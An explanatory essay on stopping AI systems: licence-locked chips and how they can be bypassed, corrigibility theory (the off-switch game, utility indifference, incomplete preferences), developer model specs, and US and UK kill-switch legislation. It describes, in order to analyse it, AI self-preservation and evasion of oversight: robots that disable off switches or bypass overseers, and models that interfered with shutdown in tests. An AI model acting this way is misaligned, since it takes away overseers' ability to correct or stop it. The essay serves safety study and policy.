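Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip should need a new message each minute to keep running. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that an issuer has time to restore a broken connection or send licences another way. A few days make little difference if a shipment of chips is stolen, but they are far too long if an AI agent is copying a hospital's records.

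Let L be the length of a licence and r the time between renewals. A chip that renews its licence just before the issuer decides to stop it can keep running for L. If the issuer's computers fail just before a chip is due to renew, the chip has L − r left and will stop unless the outage ends within that time.

With a weekly licence, some chips can keep running for up to seven days after a stop is ordered. If renewals are spread evenly over the week, the average delay is three and a half days. With Buterin's shared signature, all the chips stop together, but they can still run for up to a week after the last signature.

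A one-minute licence stops a chip within about a minute if the issuer refuses to renew it, but it makes every chip depend on the issuer's computers. An issuer that is available 99.99% of the time is unavailable for about 53 of the 525,600 minutes in a year. If each outage lasts five minutes, every chip halts ten or eleven times a year.

A grace period would prevent most of these halts. Letting chips run for nine minutes after a one-minute licence expires has the same effect as issuing ten-minute licences and renewing them every minute.

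| Length of licence | Renewed | Longest a chip runs after the issuer refuses | Outage that every chip survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Every minute | 1 minute | None |
| 10 minutes | Every minute | 10 minutes | Up to 9 minutes |
| 1 day | Every hour | 24 hours | Up to 23 hours |
| 7 days | Every day | 7 days | Up to 6 days |
| 7 days | Every 7 days | 7 days | None |

A chip can't distinguish a refusal from an outage, so a licence long enough to keep it running through an outage can also keep it running for just as long after a refusal. In the hospital example, the monitor raised the alarm at minute 2 and the harm became irreversible at minute 20. If the issuer refused renewal immediately, ten-minute licences would stop the agent by minute 12, but one-day licences would almost always expire too late to prevent the harm.

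Issuers can avoid part of this trade-off by combining a long licence with an ordinary stop order. Owners who cooperate would stop their chips within seconds, and the chips of those who blocked the order would stop within days, when their licences expired. This doesn't help if a machine that blocks the order can do its damage in minutes.

A backup issuer would reduce outages. If two issuers were each available 99.99% of the time, their failures were independent, and either could renew a licence, they would both be down for about a third of a second a year. But a chip would then stop only if both issuers refused to renew its licence, and thieves would have two keys to target.

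Shorter licences also have to be issued more often. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have a thousand security blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day, which comes to about 23,000 licences a second. One-minute licences would require nearly 17 million a second. Buterin's scheme needs three signatures a week, however many chips there are.

### Chips that need no licence

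A licence requirement doesn't affect chips already in use, unless their owners install an update that adds one. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continues, and every chip sold from today needs a licence while old chips keep working, licensed chips would provide 90% of computing power after 33 months and 99% after about five and a half years. A pause couldn't achieve the cuts that Buterin wants before then.

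Even a 99% cut would leave all the old chips running. Together they would have as much computing power as the world has today, which was enough to train today's models.

Manufacturers would also need 18 months to four years of development before they could sell the first licensed chip, according to CNAS. Ansari cites an estimate of four more years for the chips to spread widely, which brings the total to between five and a half and eight years. Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last that long, because the scheme depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips.

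If a smuggled chip needs its own licence, the issuer can refuse to renew that licence, but an older chip that needs no licence can run anywhere. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was involved in efforts to smuggle its products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

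To refuse the right licences, an issuer has to know where the chips are. One method sends a chip a cryptographic challenge from a trusted computer at a known location and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without moving the chip or extracting its secret key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

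*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that new chips work only if they can prove their location. It also recommends placing limits on selling chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. This would make chips easier to track, but it would give the data centres' owners more control over who can use AI.

Better software would weaken the scheme too. Suppose improvements halve the computing power needed for a given result each year. Two years into a pause that cut computing power by 90%, the remaining 10% could do what 40% could have done at the start. Developers can also train models over the internet on scattered machines, which makes it harder to find the unlicensed chips they use.

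### Breaking the lock

Someone who owns a chip can tamper with it in a laboratory. CNAS notes that manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. A precise cut or well-timed change in voltage can defeat a lock that depends on a single circuit.

Petrie would put thousands of security blocks in each chip, next to circuits needed for ordinary calculations. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging those circuits. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, the attacker must disable 5,000, and each attempt has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip undamaged. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the chip survives them all is 0.999^5000, or 0.7%. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely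 used AI chip.

The calculation does not account for common-cause failures. A flaw in the design of the blocks could let an attacker open all 10,000 the same way, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. Ansari notes that flexHEG's single guarantee processor, in a sealed enclosure, is easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks but creates a single point of failure.

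Petrie's main concern is a secret project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A government that openly seized a data centre would be harder to resist. Ansari argues that international agreements only need inspectors to be able to detect tampering, as they do with nuclear materials. This works for slow violations, but an inspector who finds a seal a month after it was broken can't stop a dangerous model that has been running since then.

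It might be easier to steal the issuer's private key, which would let a thief sign any number of licences. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. The issuer also has to avoid losing the key, because destroying every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Keeping backups in several places makes that less likely but gives thieves more copies to steal.

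### The power to withhold permission

Whoever signs the licences can shut down a company's AI systems or a country's AI industry simply by not renewing them. Ansari considers this political objection to remote disablement more important than the technical ones, because many governments would not accept such dependence on one authority. Merely threatening to refuse a licence could win the issuer concessions on trade or defence.

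Designers can divide this power by requiring signatures from several governments. Petrie and colleagues also propose a baseline set of rules, which they compare to a bill of rights. If a licence expired, the chip could still do work too small to be dangerous, or work that the authorities had irrevocably approved as safe. But nobody could reliably force owners to update these rules, so a loophole might be permanent. An approved model might also prove dangerous years later.

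Buterin's all-or-nothing approval removes the temptation to switch off a rival. But the authorities also can't stop one reckless laboratory without stopping every data centre that uses the same kind of hardware, including those that serve hospitals. The authorities would be reluctant to do that unless they were sure the danger was extreme. Because all three signatures are necessary, any one of the signing bodies could halt the world's industrial AI chips on its own, through caution, blackmail or a lost key.

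Countries that can manufacture advanced chips could escape the restrictions by making chips without locks. Petrie and colleagues say this would take time, so an agreement could bind such a country for a while but not permanently. They also suggest a version that verifies how people use chips but cannot block any use. This would give governments no new power to coerce, but the chips would no longer stop by default.

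### What existed by December 2026

Many of the parts for such hardware were already on sale. The H100 has secret keys built in at the factory, starts only with software signed by its manufacturer, and can prove to another computer which software it is running. Intel has sold processor features under licence through Intel On Demand. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module in an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to Wired (2024).

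Nobody had publicly shown a complete off-switch of the kind Petrie describes. In April 2026 Ansari classed such switches as plausible ideas without working prototypes, and ranked control by several signatories lower, as "speculative".

Location checks had advanced further. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers had demonstrated the timing method on H100 chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, may have said otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could meet the requirements.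 Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

American lawmakers considered chip licences and then retreated. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster originally planned a bill that would also have prevented chips from starting up without an export licence. An earlier version of the Chip Security Act would have required the Department of Commerce to assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, including a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Center warned that such additions could create new security weaknesses.

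The version Representative Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is much narrower. It would require some way of showing whether exporters' AI chips had been illegally diverted, which could be as simple as regular inspections. It specifies that nothing in the text directs the government to require a kill switch, or a location check that involves physical changes to the hardware. On 9 December The Business Times reported that the House of Representatives had included the Chip Security Act in its final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

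Huizenga's text also exempts chips inside the United States, so even if the law works perfectly, it will place no new limits on the American data centres where companies such as OpenAI train their most advanced models.

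## Whether an AI system has reason to accept an override

Without a lock in the chip, a stop order may fail if the system works against it. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That is simple if the machine does nothing to prevent it. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to work out when a system that pursues goals would have this disposition, and how to build it in otherwise.

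### Why a system might avoid shutdown

A system can have reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Suppose a robot scores 1 for fetching a cup of coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 5% chance that someone switches it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its expected score from 0.95 to 1. If the robot always takes the action with the highest expected score, it will disable the switch unless doing so carries a penalty of more than 0.05. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, traces the general argument to Steve Omohundro, who pointed out in 2008 that staying on helps with almost any objective.

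The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the argument more exact in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which considers an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the last step. Under these assumptions, the agent prevents shutdown if it expects to do more good by running, and causes shutdown if it expects to do more good by stopping. It leaves the button alone only if it expects to do exactly as much good either way, which would be a coincidence.

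Researchers disagree more about how many goals lead to this behaviour. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that most do, because shutdown closes off options. In a simplified version of the argument, switching off leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves four others within reach. If someone ranks the five outcomes at random, switching off comes top only a fifth of the time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three objections: avoiding shutdown is not in itself a catastrophe, feasible technical measures might remove the problem, and what holds for most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. The last objection is strong, since developers don't choose goals at random. But it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, whose owner chose its goal deliberately and which still scores higher if it disables the switch. In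 tests, AI models have sometimes interfered with shutdown, and Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some did so despite explicit instructions to allow it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would change if a robot were unsure of its goal. Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is, because people can't write down everything they want. The robot moves first and has three options:

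- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

If the human never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good for the robot as either alternative, and strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm. The human lets the good actions through and stops the bad ones, so the robot gains information by waiting and loses nothing. Someone pressing the switch is therefore evidence that the action would have been a mistake, whereas to the coffee robot it is just an obstacle. The argument fails if presses are unrelated to the action's value, as they would be if lightning struck the switch.

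Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the robot would do better to switch itself off, which is worth 0. If the human judges wrongly with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting for the human to decide is therefore worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. This is above 0 when e is less than 3/7, so the robot defers if the human is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

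Suppose the robot believes the action is good with probability 0.9. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7, and waiting has an expected value of 9 − 11e, so the robot defers only if e is below 2/11.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | The robot waits if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 42.9% |
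| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18.2% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

The more confident a robot is, the less it defers to a human. A robot with no doubt would defer only to a human who never errs. The consequences of not deferring also get worse as its confidence rises. At 60% confidence, a robot that distrusts the human switches itself off, which wastes an opportunity but does no damage. At 90% confidence, it goes ahead without asking.

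An AI system sometimes has good reason not to accept an override. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. The danger is that an overconfident robot will bypass a human who could have corrected its mistake. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20 and no action 0, and the human is wrong a quarter of the time. If the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 90%, it values acting at 7 and waiting for the human's decision at 6.25, so it acts. If the true chance is 50%, acting is in fact worth −5, while waiting would have been worth 1.25.

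The kind of human error also matters. At 90%, an overseer who catches every bad action but also stops a quarter of the good ones makes waiting worth only 6.75, so the robot acts without waiting. The robot still defers to an overseer who never stops a good action, even one who misses nearly all the bad ones. So a robot that sees little danger has the most reason to evade a cautious overseer, the kind people want when a mistake could be irreversible.

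In these calculations, people are equally likely to err whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mostly when the stakes are low, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

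### Why doubt does not last

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot designed to be more unsure of itself than the evidence warrants produces less value for its owner, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company selling such a system would be under pressure to reduce the doubt.

The robot's doubt also shrinks as it learns. After watching its owner make a thousand decisions, it may move from the first row of the table to the third, where it tolerates an error rate of 2% instead of 43%. In the game, the human's decision is the only source of information about what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, look up what it needs to know, and decide for itself.

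The original game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth, although an AI system may have seen much that its overseers have not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that a system may then do best by avoiding shutdown, even if it wants only to help and the human is perfectly rational. For example, an agent might detect a failing disk in a hospital's database and start copying the patients' records to safety. The staff see only a sudden mass copy, which usually means theft, so they would be right to stop it on the evidence they have. The agent serves them better by not asking, but from the outside its behaviour looks the same as that of an agent stealing the records. Communication between the two sides does not always help, because a limited channel can make the system defer less.

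### Building acceptance in directly

Other researchers have tried to make a system accept shutdown regardless of what it believes about its overseers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets three requirements for such a system: people can safely turn it off, it neither blocks nor triggers the shutdown mechanism, and it works effectively the rest of the time. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, and a system that does nothing meets the first two.

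Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the idea of corrigibility in 2015 and looked for a term that designers could add to a system's goal to make it corrigible. Their main candidate was utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong had proposed in 2010. Suppose finishing a job is worth 100 to the system and shutdown is worth 0. The designers add a bonus of 100 if someone presses the shutdown button. If q is the chance of a press, the system's expected value is (1 − q) × 100 + q × (0 + 100) = 100. This total doesn't depend on q, so the system gains nothing by making a press less likely.

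But the system also gains nothing by keeping the button in working order. If the wire breaks and repairing it would take 1 off the system's total, the system leaves it broken. It may also write helper programs that have no off switch. The bonus always brings the total to 100, however well things go after a press, so the system has no reason to prepare for an orderly handover. The bonus must also be exactly right. If it brought the total to 110, the system would gain by provoking people into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary, the best available was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and turning itself off.

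Interruptions during training cause a separate problem. If a warehouse robot's supervisor stops it every time it enters the loading bay, it may learn to avoid the bay or the supervisor. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong proved in 2016 that some learning methods avoid this problem. These methods can learn the value of the best action even when the robot does something else, so if interruptions are not too frequent, the robot ends up with the behaviour it would have learned without them. The stops then don't teach the robot avoidance, but it still has a reason to resist being switched off if staying on helps it do its task better.

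Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between futures of different lengths. It would prefer good work to bad over five days or over three, but it would not rank five days against three. This differs from indifference: someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever adds a small bonus, whereas someone who can't compare a career in music with one in law will still be undecided after an offer of an extra $100. An agent with gaps of this kind would not give anything up to run for longer, and a slight error in a bonus would not lead it to resist shutdown.

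The gaps have their own weaknesses. An agent that could run for five days and score 10 might accept three days and a score of 5, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for five days and a score of 8, which is worse by its own standards than the option it started with. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already passed up would prevent this, but developers would have to train that rule into the agent too. Further training for performance might also remove the gaps, since an agent that keeps running usually gets more done. And like Armstrong's indifferent system, an agent with no reason to disable its switch may have no reason to repair it.

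In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi instead ranks the agent's aims and scores each one separately. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success on lower aims can't make up for failure on a higher one. For example, if the agent loses 100 points for disobeying a stop and everything else can add at most 50, disobeying always leaves it with a lower total. This holds however confident the agent is in its plan, which removes the weakness of the off-switch game. Because keeping the switch usable ranks second, the agent also has a reason to repair it, which an indifferent system lacks.

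Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible even when it has information that its overseers lack. The result extends to tasks with many steps and to agents that create other agents. If the agent has to learn the five scores from data, the guarantee becomes a limit on the probability of a violation, and the limit loosens as the learning errors grow. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends heavily on whether a trained model has learned what an order to stop is. An agent that misclassified a genuine order as a forgery could ignore it and still give itself the highest score for deference.

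Tampering is harder to deal with because, if attackers can rewrite the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the altered version will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves this by showing that such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. Checks are possible over a fixed number of steps, but they don't cover what the agent does afterwards.

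### Several overseers who disagree

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of more than one human to future work, but shared control requires at least two. Suppose three people oversee the robot that is 90% sure of its action. Each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The robot can still act immediately, with an expected value of 7. The last column repeats the calculation with a bad outcome of −1,000 instead of −20, which lowers the expected value of acting immediately to −91.

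| What it takes to stop the robot | Good actions stopped | Bad actions allowed | Value of waiting | Value of waiting if the bad outcome is −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single overseer objects | 10% | 10% | 7.90 | −1.90 |
| Any one of three objects | 27.1% | 0.1% | 6.56 | 6.46 |
| Two of three object | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8.69 | 5.95 |
| All three object | 0.1% | 27.1% | 8.45 | −18.11 |

The robot would defer to any one of the three overseers alone, but if each can stop it, waiting is worth less than acting, so it has reason to bypass them all. When the robot sees only moderate danger, it therefore has most reason to evade the rule that catches the most bad actions. When the bad outcome is −1,000, that same rule becomes the most valuable to the robot. Letting any overseer stop the system therefore works well if the system takes catastrophe seriously, but poorly if it has wrongly ruled catastrophe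 out.

The overseers in this example disagree because some of them are mistaken, but overseers can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose a dam's AI system can release water, which is worth +10 to an upstream town and −20 to a downstream one. If the system counts the towns equally, the total is −10 and it keeps the gates shut. If it gives the upstream town three times the weight, the total is +10 and it opens them. The system would learn nothing from a downstream order to stop, because it already knew that the downstream town would lose. The off-switch game gives a system reason to defer only when it can learn something from the order, so the game gives it no reason to defer here.

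Letting the system choose whom to obey would make this worse. If it can propose a bad action to each of the three overseers in turn until one approves, it gets approval 27.1% of the time (bottom row of the table). Whatever the stopping rule, the action is then stopped only if all three object. A system that can predict its overseers' answers would do better still by going straight to the most lenient one.

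It is safer to settle who has authority over the system before it runs. A device outside the system can hold the list of authorised people, check their signatures and count their votes, so that the system receives one order and has nothing to interpret. If a case is unclear, the system can pause while the overseers resolve it. Pausing gives each overseer a veto that someone could abuse, but the system doesn't have to judge its own supervisors.

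### What developers ask of their models

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, meant to guide the models it builds itself in 2027 and beyond. The code forbids these models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it aims to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But a written rule does not guarantee that a trained model will follow it.

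In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He describes a new section that requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any evidence that they are misaligned or that someone has compromised their oversight. Models must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work, a rule that addresses Soares and colleagues' concern about helper programs. They should also treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test.

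The Spec also allows a model to warn people that they are making a mistake and suggest that they reconsider, but the model should not act on its own prediction of what they would eventually decide, however confident it is. A robot in the off-switch game acts on such a prediction once it is sure enough. OpenAI is therefore asking for more deference than a wish to be helpful would produce, so it has to train the model to defer further. Mowshowitz welcomes the section on oversight but complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The agent with the failing disk is a hard case. Under the Spec, it should report the fault and accept a stop, even if the hospital loses the records.

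OpenAI handles conflicting instructions with a ranking it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described it in March, and Mowshowitz finds it essentially unchanged. The company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This ranking settles a dispute between a developer and a user, but can't by itself settle one between two users of equal rank. It also suits ordinary instructions better than orders to stop. If a developer's instruction to continue always outranked a user's order to stop, the person closest to the harm could not halt it. The chain doesn't include regulators or courts, which would have to give their orders to the company instead of the model.

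## Who holds the legal power to stop an AI system

To stop a model, regulators and courts have to order the company that runs it to do so, and they need a law that authorizes the order. In June 2026 the US government had no law written for that purpose, so the Department of Commerce placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from Anthropic. Anthropic said officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Amazon researchers had found they could get the model to identify security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

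NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide for British businesses, points out that the order also cut off the UK without warning. In the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, cited the order as a reason to worry about depending on foreign suppliers, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

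### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), to replace this improvised use of export law with an explicit power. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, says the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require large AI companies to be able to carry one out.

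The bill covers a company if it operates a large AI system or a product built on one, offers that technology to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' income. A system is large if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. Organisations that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

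Because the threshold is tied to current prices, a model could leave the bill's scope without becoming any safer. If cloud prices fell by 30% a year, the computing behind a $150 million model would cost $105 million after one year and $73.5 million after two, at which point the bill would no longer cover the model. The Secretary could correct this in the yearly update of both definitions that the bill requires.

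Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. Many emergencies would be over by then, so the Secretary would often need another source of warning.

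The power to order a stop depends on a "covered incident", which can be any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
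- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm, so the Secretary could act on an early warning, but the incident must already have occurred. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill refers to credible risk in the part about companies' graded responses, but the emergency power requires an actual incident. Intelligence reports that a model was about to attack a power grid would not be enough unless the model had already disobeyed, hidden something or otherwise met the definition.

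The definition of loss of control is very broad. It includes serious examples, such as a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but is not limited to them. An agent that deletes a customer's files against instructions has arguably pursued an unintended goal. A Secretary who wanted to act against a company could therefore probably find grounds in the definition.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto it. The action must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance by audit or inspection. The Secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

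A company that objects to the order has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond by then, the petition is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days.

A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the required shutdown capability and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The larger fine comes to at most $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay for refusing. The Secretary could still refer the refusal to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

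### Tests and unreleased models

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing". This makes sense for ordinary experiments, because a developer who tests whether a model resists shutdown should not face a government order for discovering that it does.

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI says happened during an internal evaluation. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the exemption applied. The government could have replied that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had left it. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide. An order would remain in force while the court considered the question, but a cautious Secretary might not issue one on such uncertain grounds.

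The bill's scope also depends on hosted services. A laboratory that spent $1 billion on a model, kept it for its own research and sold nothing would not be covered. A company that sells other models could argue that an unreleased one is not covered either, because it earns nothing. The bill does not cover a developer that only publishes weights for others to run, and an order to that developer could not stop their copies.

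### Attempts in the Senate

The bill's sponsors introduced it in the US House of Representatives in July, but it had not become law by December 2026. If both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried a faster route with a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the bill would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but let companies decide when to use it. This avoids giving an official power over the industry, but it leaves the decision with companies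 that lose money by stopping and pay for only part of the harm if they don't.

Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay. Paul also asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That objection is weaker against the House bill, whose thresholds would exclude any medical practice. But a prescription tool built on a large company's model would stop working if the government shut that model down, so doctors would still need a substitute.

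Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern neural networks, told CNN that week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). There is good reason to share his doubt. A law can require a company to build a switch and punish it for not using one, but a system much more capable than its overseers might defeat either bill by disabling the switch or persuading them that everything was fine. This is a weaker objection to having a switch now, while people can still stop the systems they run, and they could use the years in which a switch works to find something better.

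Other senators were negotiating a bill that would place a duty of care on AI developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. According to The News International, officials could block dangerous models by obtaining court injunctions, so they would have to convince a judge. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A Republican objection then blocked another safety bill, from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*.

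### Britain's refusal

The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment that MPs proposed to a cybersecurity bill, would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important networks, and that this carried a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister could act before the catastrophe began, but only after the networks had been compromised.

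Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could reopen only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. Because the order goes to whoever operates the computers, it could stop an open-weight model whose developer was abroad or unknown. But the amendment covers an AI system only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or providers of essential services, can use it. A model still in private training might therefore be exempt, as it might be under the American bill.

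The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order and try to arrange a debate in both houses. If officials enforced the rules by closing premises or switching off systems themselves, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who led the proposal, told the Commons in June that Britain was "helpless to act in an AI emergency", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment. Members of the House of Lords proposed a similar power around the start of September, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

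The UK government rejected the "kill switch" proposal on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model at home would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes a BBC report, says the proposal could still progress through Parliament but was unlikely to become law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that cutting off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in America.

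This is a strong argument against relying on a British switch to prevent human extinction. It doesn't apply to Sobel's narrower case, in which an AI system running in a British data centre attacks British hospitals. Stopping that system would help even if other copies kept running abroad. The government may think it has enough power already. The cybersecurity bill would let it direct regulated organisations to act when an actual or threatened security compromise puts national security at risk, according to CMS's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Sobel's amendment would add the equipment and rehearsals that a data centre might need to obey such an order quickly.

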